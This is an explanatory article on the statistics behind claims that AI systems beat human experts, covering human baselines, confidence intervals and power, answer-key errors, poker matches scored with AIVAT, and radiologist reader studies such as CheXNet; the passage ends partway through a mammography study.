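# Statistical and motivational pitfalls in claims that AI beats human experts

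## What it means to say that AI beats experts

When researchers report that an artificial intelligence (AI) system beats human experts, they are reporting a comparison in which people and the system attempt the same kind of task, someone scores the attempts, and a statistic summarizes the difference. The people's measured performance is called the human baseline. Psychologists made such comparisons long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinicians' informal predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas generally did as well or better. In chess, the rules determine who wins, as when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Diagnosis, programming and language have no such rules, so researchers decide whom to test, on what tasks, for how long and how to score the results. Each of these decisions can create a gap between people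 and machine or hide one.

### The parts of a comparison

A comparison between AI and human experts has six parts: the people, the tasks, the conditions, the scoring, the statistic, and the headline claim. SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tests from 2019, shows how inconsistent these parts can be. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traced the origin of its human baseline and found that most of the people were crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. The AI systems answered every test item, but on six of the ten tests the people answered only 100, which was 3% of the items in one set of yes/no questions. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one test to $23.75 on others. The official answers contained errors. On most tests the human score was based on a majority vote of several workers, but on one it was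 the mean of individual scores.

All this led to the finding that the best systems outperformed humans on six of ten tests, and to claims of superhuman language understanding. Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence for those claims. They added that the same flaws mean there is no proof that people were still better either.

Readers can seldom reconstruct all six parts from what researchers publish. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports that introduced tests for AI systems that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one gave the time limit for the human participants. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) cites a claim of better-than-human image classification that rested on one human annotator. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, a developer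 should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, how long they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. Even a fully reported result is only as general as its set of tasks, and, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, the party making the claim picks that set.

### Five claims under one headline

The word "human" in a headline can refer to at least five different baselines. In a hypothetical test, 25 specialists and an AI system answer the same 100 questions, and the AI gets 78 right.

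| Yardstick | Score | Does the AI, at 78, beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| The average specialist | 70 | Yes |
| The median specialist | 74 | Yes |
| The best specialist in the room | 91 | No |
| The best specialist in the world | Not tested | Unknown |
| The 25 as a team, by majority vote | 88 | No |

A few weak scores can pull the average below the median, so an AI can beat the average specialist and still lose to more than half of the specialists. Beating the best participant in a study is a harder test, but how hard depends on who took part. Only a win over the best humans anywhere counts as superhuman, and few fields outside games have a ranking that identifies those people. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a common scale of AI ability in which "competent" starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and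 "virtuoso" at the 99th, while "superhuman" means better than everyone.

Beating a team of experts is different from beating one expert, because team members can make up for one another's gaps and errors. In forecasting, recent studies define "superforecaster level" by the combined predictions of many experts, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), so readers who picture one gifted forecaster will underestimate the standard.

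The same result can show AI beating or losing to humans, depending on how the human scores are combined. FrontierMath is a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions, in advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest at MIT in which eight teams of students and specialists had 4.5 hours to solve 23 of its problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of them. The average team solved 19%, but 35% were solved by at least one team. So the AI beat the average team and lost to the eight teams combined. The first comparison favors the AI because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, which lowers the average, and the second favors the humans because it gives them eight attempts at each problem to the AI's one. The AI's lead over the average team was also smaller than one problem.

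A rank can also hide an uneven record. On *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built on programming contests, o4-mini-high earned a rating in the top 11.8% of human contestants. It performed at 1600 or better on only 32.5% of problems, compared with 56.2% for people with similar ratings. Its share was about the same as that of people rated 1600 to 1700. But it reached 2400 or better slightly more often than people with ratings similar to its own, on 5.0% of problems against 4.0%. Calling it better than 88% of contestants is accurate about its rating but overstates its typical performance.

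### How sure the numbers are

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapt the idea from international guidelines for clinical trials. Their version has four components: the population, the way of gathering data, the measure, and the way of combining the measurements into one number. If the claim is the modest one, that the AI beats the average specialist, then the estimand in the invented test is the AI's percentage correct minus the average specialist's, over all specialists and all questions of this kind. The estimate from the study is 78 − 70 = 8 points.

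A different group of 25 specialists would have had a different average score. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of sampling alone. If the specialists' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points (roughly, a typical score is 15 points from the average), the average of 25 scores has a standard error of 15/√25 = 3 points.

The questions are also a sample, and the AI gets some right that most specialists miss, and vice versa. If the gap between AI and specialists has a standard deviation of 40 points from question to question, 100 questions contribute a standard error of 40/√100 = 4 points. The two sources of error are independent, so the total standard error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points.

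Whether to include the 4 in the sum depends on what is being estimated. *New Report*, guidance published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on the test's own questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on all similar questions. The difference between two AI models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

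A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies. It extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the claim is only about these 100 questions, and the AI always gives the same answers, the standard error is 3 points and the interval for the AI's lead runs from 2.1 to 13.9 points. If the claim is about questions of this kind in general, the standard error is 5 points and the interval runs from −1.8 to 17.8, which includes zero. The data therefore support the claim that the AI beat the average specialist on this test, but they leave open whether it is better than the average specialist at such questions.

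The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true difference were zero and every other assumption of the analysis held. A two-sided p-value counts extreme results in both directions, and here, with the standard error of 5, it is 0.11. A one-sided p-value counts only those in the AI's favour, which halves it to 0.055. Both are above the customary cut-off of 0.05. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, regard the one-sided version as appropriate when the question runs in one direction, such as whether a new drug is at least as good as the old one. They also stress that the assumptions include honest selection, so a p-value published because it was small no longer has its usual meaning.

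Trained people often misread the p-value of 0.11 as an 11% chance that the AI is no better than the specialists. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found misreadings of this sort in every group. The 0.11 also doesn't show that the AI and the specialists are equally good, since the interval still includes an AI lead of 17 points.

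Statistical power is the probability, calculated before a study, that its result will pass the cut-off if a real difference of a given size exists. With a standard error of 5 points, the two-sided test needs an observed gap of about 9.8 points. If the true gap is 8 points, the power is only 36%. Tripling both the number of specialists and the number of questions would raise it to just under 80%. Testing a thousand specialists on the same 100 questions would raise it only to about 51%, because the chance variation from the choice of questions would remain. Even when two studies each have 80% power to detect a real effect, Greenland and colleagues calculate that one will detect it and the other will miss it about a third of the time.

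### When people wrote the answer key

All of this arithmetic assumes that the scores are accurate. A chess result needs no answer key, but a test of diagnosis or reading usually does, and people write the key, often by majority vote. If 5 of the 100 official answers in the invented test are wrong, a flawless AI would score 95, while a specialist who made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key could score 100.

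Errors in answer keys are common enough to matter. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people items from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony and moral judgement. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective topics, and some of these items may have no single right answer. But answer keys also contain errors in mathematics, where problems do have right answers. According to the change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the benchmark's maintainers corrected 123 problems in its three lower tiers and removed five in June 2026. An earlier entry, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, concerns a problem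 whose statement was faulty. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as worded.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, showed that an answer key based only on human opinion can sometimes be enough to certify that a machine is better than the humans at sorting items into categories. Their method puts an upper bound on the humans' accuracy and a lower bound on the machine's, then checks whether the machine's lower bound is higher.

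The ceiling comes from how often annotators, the people who label the items, agree with one another. Two annotators agree whenever both are right, and sometimes when both are wrong. Provided that one annotator's being right does not make another's less likely, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. It follows that

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement),

where the average covers every pairing, including each annotator with himself or herself. Leaving out those self-pairings gives a lower, approximate ceiling. If annotators agree 81% of the time, their average accuracy is at most 90%.

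The lower bound on the machine's accuracy is the rate at which it agrees with the majority vote. When the vote is wrong, the machine is wrongly marked correct if it agrees and wrongly marked incorrect if it gives the right answer. Xu and colleagues assume that in these cases the machine is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. The first error is then no more likely than the second, so the agreement rate does not overstate the machine's true accuracy.

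One test has 10,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The method gave a ceiling of 90.4% for the average annotator, or 87.9% in the approximate version. A 2020 model called SemBERT agreed with the vote 91.9% of the time, and the method gave more than 99.9% confidence that SemBERT was better than the average annotator. On a smaller test of 1,821 film-review sentences, the best model also exceeded the ceiling, but the confidence was only 62%.

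The floor depends on an assumption that may not hold for language models. Xu and colleagues confirmed it on computer-generated pictures, where they knew the true answers and the models were object detectors that counted coloured shapes. A language model that learned from the same sort of annotators who wrote the answer key may well repeat their mistakes, and then its agreement with the vote overstates its accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true answers as a check where possible. "Superhuman" in their title means better than the average annotator, which is the lowest bar in the table above, with crowdworkers in place of experts.

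A comparison can go wrong in several ways besides a faulty answer key. Luck can decide any contest of limited length, and poker matches between AI systems and professionals are the clearest case. Small samples of experts and cases make the result less precise, a common weakness in studies of doctors. The human baseline also depends on which people are chosen and how their scores are combined. People who earn little for a right answer may not try their best. They also tire over a long session, whereas the algorithm, as Cowley and colleagues observe, does not. Unequal conditions, such as different tools, information or numbers of attempts, can favour either side.

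## Luck and the length of a match

A single game reveals little about which player is better, because the result depends partly on luck. A longer match averages out the luck, but slowly. If the results of single games have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent games has a standard error of σ/√n. The 95% confidence interval around that average just excludes zero when the winner's average lead per game, the margin, equals 1.96 standard errors. Solving for n gives the length of the match:

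n ≈ (1.96 × σ / margin)²

Showing a margin half as large therefore takes four times as many games. If every game is scored 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, σ is about 0.5 for evenly matched players. A program that wins 60% of its games, 0.1 above an even record, needs about 96 games to show that margin, and one that wins 55% needs about 384.

If the true margin is exactly the one in the formula, a match of this length still fails to show a difference about half the time, because luck puts the observed margin below the true one and the confidence interval then includes zero. Reaching 80% power requires replacing 1.96 with 2.8 in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of games.

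### Five games of Go

In October 2015 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, won all five games of a formal match against Fan Hui, the European champion. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Approximate formulas for the 95% confidence interval are too rough for so few games, but the exact interval is easy to calculate. A program with a true win rate of p wins five games out of five with probability p⁵. The lower end of the interval is the win rate that makes this probability 2.5%, which is 48%. So a perfect score over five games doesn't quite rule out that the loser is the better player. Six wins out of six would, because the lower end is then 54%.

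For the 4–1 score against Lee, the same method gives an interval from 28% to 99%. A player evenly matched with the opponent wins at least four of five games 19% of the time. The score alone doesn't rule out that Lee was the stronger player.

Later games settled whether Go programs had passed the best humans. Around New Year 2017, a newer version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, which puts the lower end of the interval for its win rate at 94%. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. DeepMind also reported that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, had beaten the version that played Lee by 100 games to 0. The online games were fast, and the versions that played after March 2016 were stronger than the one Lee faced. These results therefore leave some doubt about how strong AlphaGo was when it played Lee, but very little about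 how strong it was a year later.

### Claudico and the disputed tie

Poker is much noisier than Go. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards, share up to five public ones, and may bet up to all their chips. Researchers measure the winner's margin in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, abbreviated mbb per hand. Professionals regard 50 mbb per hand as a sizable margin.

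The standard deviation of a single poker hand's result is hundreds of times larger than a winning margin of 50 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, calculated the standard deviation for professionals who had played against the program DeepStack. For the eleven who played at least 3,000 hands, it ranged from 16,000 to 28,000 mbb. With that much variation, a match would need between about 400,000 and 1.2 million hands for a margin of 50 mbb to be about twice its standard error.

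Claudico, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four leading specialists in April and May 2015. The humans won 732,713 chips, a margin of 91.6 mbb per hand with a big blind of 100 chips. The university's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a statistical tie, and Tuomas Sandholm, the project leader, described such a tie as "a tremendous achievement". In the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), Doug Polk, one of the four professionals, called the humans' lead "a pretty good win ratio" and doubted that the scientists would have spoken of a tie if Claudico had been ahead.

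Ganzfried, one of Claudico's creators, came closer to Polk's view. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015), he called the match a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level.

*Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reports that the humans led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands, when a lead of around 600,000 counted as statistically significant. The typical lead from luck alone grows with the square root of the number of hands, so the threshold at 80,000 hands is about 830,000 chips for the 95% level and about 690,000 for the 90% level. The final lead of 732,713 falls between these two thresholds, as Ganzfried said.

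These thresholds imply a standard error of about 53 mbb and a 95% interval for the humans' margin from about −12 to 195. The interval lies almost entirely above zero, so "tie" was a poor word for the result. But the university was right that the match fell short of the usual standard. About 102,000 hands at the same margin would have met it.

The humans won at 149 mbb per hand over the first 42,100 hands, but at only 28 over the remaining 37,900. If the organizers had stopped halfway, they would have announced a significant human victory.

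The organizers had tried to reduce the effect of luck through duplicate scoring. They paired the four professionals, and the two members of each pair played the same hands against Claudico with the cards reversed. In Ganzfried's example, one human holds aces against the computer's kings and wins $5,000, while the partner holds the kings against the computer's aces and loses $10,000. Although the first human won, the pair lost $5,000 overall, which suggests that the computer played better.

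But duplicate scoring cancels only the luck of the deal. Cloud and Laber trained a neural network to predict the result of a hand from the cards alone, and for most players the cards explained between 0% and 2% of the variance. Nearly all the rest came from the players' partly random choices and how these combined with the cards. The network may have missed some of the effect of the cards, but if the estimate is roughly right, duplicate scoring removed little of the noise.

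The individual totals were even noisier. Bjorn Li finished 529,033 chips ahead of Claudico, Polk 213,671 ahead and Dong Kim 70,491 ahead, while Jason Les finished 80,482 behind. Each played 20,000 hands, and over that many hands luck typically moves a result by 100 mbb per hand or more. Les lost 40 mbb per hand and Kim won 35, so neither result shows whether the player was better or worse than the program.

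### Libratus and Pluribus

Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four top specialists over 20 days in January 2017, 50% more hands than Claudico had played. It won by 147 mbb per hand. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 and an interval from about 70 to 225. The noise per hand was about the same as in the Claudico match, but the margin was larger, and at that margin roughly 35,000 hands would have been enough for the interval to exclude zero.

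The p-value assumes that the hands were independent and identically distributed. This was not quite true, because the humans adapted to Libratus, and Libratus computed responses overnight to bet sizes the humans had used. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this and offer the figure mainly to give a sense of the variance. The assumption would have to be badly wrong to matter, since the margin is more than three and a half standard errors from zero. Libratus also beat each of the four players individually.

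Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built for six-player poker, won more narrowly. In its main test, one copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of thirteen who had each won more than $1 million playing poker. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25.

The margin is 48/25 = 1.92 standard errors. The one-sided p-value is 0.028, below the 0.05 cut-off. The two-sided p-value is about 0.055, just above it, and the 95% interval runs from −1 to 97. Brown and Sandholm used the one-sided test, which is defensible for a question about profit, but the result is significant only under that test.

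The match was also short for a margin of this size. If the true margin was 48, a match of 10,000 hands had only a 48% chance of passing a two-sided test. For 80% power the length would have had to be

n ≈ 10,000 × (2.8 × 25 / 48)² ≈ 21,000 hands.

In a second test, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies couldn't deliberately collude, because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are and doesn't adapt to them.

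| Opponents of Pluribus | Hands | Pluribus's margin (mbb per hand) | Standard error | One-sided p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 | −1 to 97 |
| Elias and Ferguson together | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 | 3 to 61 |
| Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 | −3 to 83 |
| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 | −14 to 64 |

Ferguson lost 15 mbb less than Elias, but that gap has a standard error of about 30 mbb, so luck could easily account for it. Brown and Sandholm suggest luck, skill and a cautious style of play as possible reasons.

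The two 10,000-hand tests together give stronger evidence for Pluribus than either does alone. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent p-values, gives a p-value of about 0.0035 for the pair, which supports the claim that Pluribus makes money against strong professionals. It doesn't show how Pluribus ranks against any one of the thirteen professionals in the main test, because Brown and Sandholm couldn't determine individual humans' win rates there with statistical significance.

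### How AIVAT removes luck

Pluribus lost chips in its main test. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give its raw result as −70 mbb per hand with a standard error of 88. Brown and Sandholm got the winning figure of 48 by applying AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, a variance reduction method that removes known luck from results without biasing the estimate.

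AIVAT builds on a statistical technique called a control variate. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity v, an analyst finds another quantity w that tends to move with v and whose true average ω is known. The analyst then averages v − c(w − ω) instead of v, where c is a constant. This leaves the true average unchanged because w − ω averages zero. With the best choice of c, the variance shrinks to (1 − ρ²) times its original size, where ρ is the correlation between v and w, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance.

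In poker, the control variate is the luck of the cards. Suppose one card is still to come, and it completes the program's hand with probability 1/4. The evaluator's value function, which estimates how many chips each situation is worth to the program, gives +900 if the card completes the hand and −100 if it doesn't. Before the deal, the situation is therefore worth 900 × 1/4 − 100 × 3/4 = 150 chips. If the card completes the hand, luck has given the program 900 − 150 = 750 chips, so AIVAT subtracts 750 from the program's result. If it doesn't, luck has taken away 250 chips, so AIVAT adds 250.

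Now suppose the program wins 1,000 chips when the card comes and loses 150 when it doesn't. The corrected results are +250 and +100, much closer together than the raw ones. The average is 137.5 chips with or without the correction.

The value function in this example was wrong about both outcomes, but the average still came out right. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) proves that this holds for any value function. The correction is the average value over all the possible outcomes minus the value of the outcome that occurred, so it averages zero. A poor value function leaves more noise in the result but doesn't bias it. Players also can't gain by changing their style to suit the calculation.

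Earlier methods made this correction for the cards, and AIVAT also makes it for the program's own decisions. Good poker players randomize, so a program might bluff with a certain hand 30% of the time and fold it 70%. The evaluator can read these probabilities from the program and treat the choice like the deal of a card.

AIVAT also takes advantage of the fact that the opponent can't see the program's private cards. The opponent would have acted the same way if the program had held other cards and made the same bets. AIVAT therefore averages the result over every set of private cards the program could have held, weighting each set by how likely the program was to make those bets with it.

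None of this works for the human players' decisions. A professional who folds might have called one time in ten or one time in two, and without knowing which, the evaluator can't calculate the average over the options. AIVAT therefore leaves the luck in these decisions uncorrected. It could produce separate figures for Elias and Ferguson only because every other player at the table was a copy of Pluribus, so the human's loss equaled the program's gain.

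Burch and colleagues measured the reduction in standard deviation over one million simulated hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, with the same program on both sides. The last column of the table shows the match lengths that the formula gives for their standard deviations.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (big blinds) | Hands needed to show a margin of 50 mbb |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won, no correction | 13.0 | 259,000 |
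| Correction for the cards | 10.6 | 174,000 |
| The same, plus some averaging over private cards | 8.0 | 99,000 |
| AIVAT | 4.0 | 25,000 |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%, so the same conclusion needed about a tenth as many hands. For Pluribus, the standard error fell from 88 to 25, so its 10,000 hands gave the same precision as about 124,000 uncorrected ones. Without AIVAT, it would have taken about 129,000 hands to show a margin of 48.

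### The weaknesses of AIVAT and its use today

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased requires the evaluator to choose the value function without looking at the hands it will correct. Kim and Sandholm broke this condition deliberately by training value functions on the public records of the main Pluribus test and then using them to correct those same hands. One function made all 14 players, Pluribus and the thirteen humans, appear to win more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible because in poker one player's gain is another's loss. Others gave tiny p-values for the conclusion that each player had won, and also for the conclusion that the same player had lost.

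Kim and Sandholm say that the original Pluribus results were correct and that they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke the rule. Sandholm helped to build Pluribus, so this is not an independent assessment. Outsiders would find it hard to make one, because the public records do not give the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions. Using the records alone, Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the luck of the cards. Their estimates of Pluribus's margin ranged from −98 to −22, with standard errors from 75 to 99. These estimates are too noisy to contradict the published margin of 48, but they show how much that result depends on knowing the program's own probabilities.

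The same paper improves the method by giving less weight to the value function's less certain estimates, which cut the number of hands required by 43%. This change may introduce a bias, which Kim and Sandholm put at about 3 mbb in their data.

Early stopping is another danger, and AIVAT does not prevent it. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated evaluators who watched an ordinary confidence interval as the hands came in and stopped at the first favorable moment. When there was no real difference between the players, 61% of these evaluators still declared one. A confidence sequence solves this problem by using a wider interval, with a 95% chance of containing the true value at every point in the match at once, so the evaluator can stop at any time.

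Li and colleagues combined confidence sequences with AIVAT and tested the method on 71,439 hands from 15 set-ups in which language models played poker. AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54, much more than in the 2017 experiments. With AIVAT, it took a median of 56.5 hands to estimate a win rate to within half a big blind, while the uncorrected estimates never reached that precision in runs of 4,000 to 5,000 hands.

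The 56.5-hand figure is less impressive than it seems because it applies to a margin of half a big blind, or 500 mbb, which is ten times what professionals regard as sizable. The fast version of the method is valid only in the limit of long matches, and its false-positive rate on the corrected hands was about 12% instead of the intended 5%. A stricter version almost never gave a false positive, but with it AIVAT shortened the matches by a factor of only about 1.4.

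AIVAT is now a routine part of testing language models at poker. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, used it to score models against GTO Wizard, a strong poker program. GPT-5.5 lost 132 ± 25 mbb per hand with only a basic prompt, and 57 ± 21 with a library of expert advice supplied during play. With the same help, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 80 ± 29 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 87 ± 64. The advice clearly helped GPT-5.5, but the ranges for the three assisted models overlap too much to rank them. The paper's title calls this expert-level poker, though the opponent was a program and every model lost to it.

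## Small samples of experts and of cases

Researchers usually compare AI systems with doctors in reader studies, in which the AI system and several clinicians, called readers, judge the same set of past cases. The cases come from hospital archives and cost little, so a study may include thousands of X-rays. But the readers are busy specialists, so many studies have four or fewer, and adding X-rays does not make up for having so few readers.

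### Why extra cases stop helping

Reader studies often report sensitivity, the percentage of patients with a disease whom a reader correctly flags, and specificity, the percentage of patients without it whom the reader correctly clears. When R readers each judge the same C cases, the variance of their average score, which is the square of its standard error, is

variance = reader variance / R + case variance / C + interaction variance / (R × C)

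Reader variance measures how much doctors differ in skill. Case variance measures how much some cases are harder than others for everyone. Interaction variance covers cases that one doctor finds easy and another finds hard, along with each doctor's own inconsistency. Adding cases shrinks the case and interaction terms toward zero but does not reduce reader variance.

Suppose the average doctor has a sensitivity of 80% and doctors' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 5 points. The reader variance is then 5² = 25. A single reading of a diseased patient scores either 100 or 0, so the total variance of one reading is 80 × 20 = 1,600. If case variance accounts for 600 of this, 975 is left for the interaction.

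| Readers | Diseased patients | Reader term | Case term | Interaction term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 6.25 | 6.00 | 2.44 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 6.25 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 6.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 100 | 1.56 | 6.00 | 0.61 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 1.56 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.5 |

Going from 1,000 patients to 10,000 barely helps a study with four readers. A study with sixteen readers and 1,000 patients does much better, and it needs 16,000 readings, compared with 40,000 for four readers and 10,000 patients.

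With four readers, the 95% confidence interval also extends more than 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean. Researchers have to estimate the spread of skill among doctors from the readers they have, and four scores can lie close together by chance. Student's t distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier, which is 3.18 for four readers. The uncertainty from having only four readers is therefore 3.18 × 5/√4, or about ±8 points, however many X-rays the study used. A sensitivity of 85% would not be enough to show that an AI system beats doctors in general.

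With two readers the uncertainty is ±45 points, because two scores give almost no information about how much doctors vary. It falls to ±12 with three readers and about ±3.6 with ten.

### These doctors, or doctors like them

Multi-reader multi-case analysis is the standard way to handle the samples of experts and cases together. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe its most common form, in which every reader judges every case with each of two imaging methods. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

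The analyst first calculates an AUC for each reader with each method. These scores are not independent, because unusually hard cases lower all of them together. The analyst estimates how strongly the scores vary together, for example by recalculating them with one case left out at a time. The remaining differences between readers reflect the readers themselves, and the analyst uses both quantities to calculate the confidence interval.

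The analyst must also decide whether to treat the readers as fixed or random. Treating them as fixed drops the reader term from the formula and limits the conclusion to how these same doctors would read new cases. Treating them as random, meaning as a sample from a larger population, keeps the reader term and extends the conclusion to similar doctors. The average score is the same either way, but the interval is usually wider for random readers.

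Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a study that draws conclusions about doctors in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and regarding the study as a first step. They complain that published papers often don't state which population their conclusions cover.

In Hillis and Schartz's worked example, the wider claim requires more cases. They used data from an earlier study in which five radiologists had looked for tears in the aorta, the body's main artery, in 114 patients, using two kinds of magnetic resonance imaging. From these data they planned a new study with 80% power to detect an AUC difference of 0.05. With the five readers treated as fixed, the study would need 126 cases. With readers treated as random, it would need 213 cases for five readers and 170 for six. Three random readers would not reach 80% power even with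 2,000 cases.

When the same doctors use both imaging methods in a study, much of the difference in skill among them cancels out, because a weak reader is weak with both. Comparing doctors with an AI system that works alone is harder in this respect, because the full spread of the doctors' skill stays in the comparison. Hillis and Schartz calculated that, in their example, eight doctors who used both methods on 134 cases gave the same statistical power as twenty doctors, ten for each method, on 135 cases.

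### CheXNet and its four radiologists

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) is a well-known example of a study that tested a fixed group of readers but made a broader claim. It reported that a Stanford University neural network of the same name detected pneumonia in chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The researchers trained the network on 98,637 images and tested it on 420 others, which four Stanford radiologists with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience also labeled.

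The test had no independent answer key. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the labels of the other three radiologists and of CheXNet in turn, then averaged the four results. They scored CheXNet the same way against the four radiologists. The measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged images that show the disease and the share of images with the disease that the reader flags. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387.

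These scores measure agreement, not correctness. The F1 score for two readers is the same whichever of them is treated as the truth, so the published averages imply that the radiologists' average F1 score with one another was about 0.37. CheXNet's labels were closer to a typical radiologist's than the radiologists' labels were to each other's. On its project page, the Stanford ML Group describes a different method, which treats the majority vote of three radiologists as the truth.

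To check whether the lead could be luck, Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 10,000 new test sets at random from the 420 images, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores each time. The average lead was 0.051, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.084, so they called it statistically significant. But every test set had the same four radiologists, so the result supports a claim about those four people only.

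The four radiologists scored 0.383, 0.356, 0.365 and 0.442, so one of them did better than CheXNet, which scored 0.435. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.039, and the standard error of their average is 0.019. With the multiplier of 3.18 for four scores, the 95% interval for the average of radiologists like these runs from about 0.33 to 0.45, which includes CheXNet's score. This calculation is rough, because the four scores depend on one another and already contain some luck from the choice of images, but the interval is too wide to show that CheXNet was better than practicing radiologists in general.

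The AI system can also be a sample of one. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) retrained CheXNet 50 times with the same settings, changing only the random order of the training images. For the same X-ray, the highest probability of disease from the 50 versions was typically more than ten times the lowest. Much of this variation did not show up in the AUC on a large test set, because errors on single patients averaged out. A published model is therefore one of many that the same training procedure could have produced, and resampling the test images does not capture this variation.

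Most of the published criticism was about other matters. According to Practical Patient Care, a trade publication, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner pointed out that doctors diagnose pneumonia from a range of information, not just X-rays. He accepted that the paper had described the task carefully, as detecting pneumonia on an X-ray, and blamed the looser wording on a tweet by Andrew Ng, its senior author, and on journalists who repeated it. Rajpurkar and colleagues had listed the lack of patient histories as a limitation.

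Other critics objected to the training labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* also notes problems with the labels' accuracy. This objection weakens the criticized paper's claims about beating earlier programs, since that test used the same kind of labels. It matters less for the comparison with doctors, because the four radiologists supplied the labels for that test.

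In 2018 the Stanford group used a stronger study design to test a successor. They compared the program with nine radiologists, using the majority vote of three other specialists as the answer key. The program performed at the radiologists' level on 11 of 14 conditions and below it on the other three.

### Six readers of mammograms

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020), a Google study in *Nature*, used more data and a better analysis. It first compared the system with the decisions radiologists had made in ordinary practice for 25,856 women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States. The system's false-positive rate was lower than the radiologists' by 1.2 percentage points in Britain and 5.7 in the United States, and its false-negative rate was lower by 2.7 and 9.4 points.

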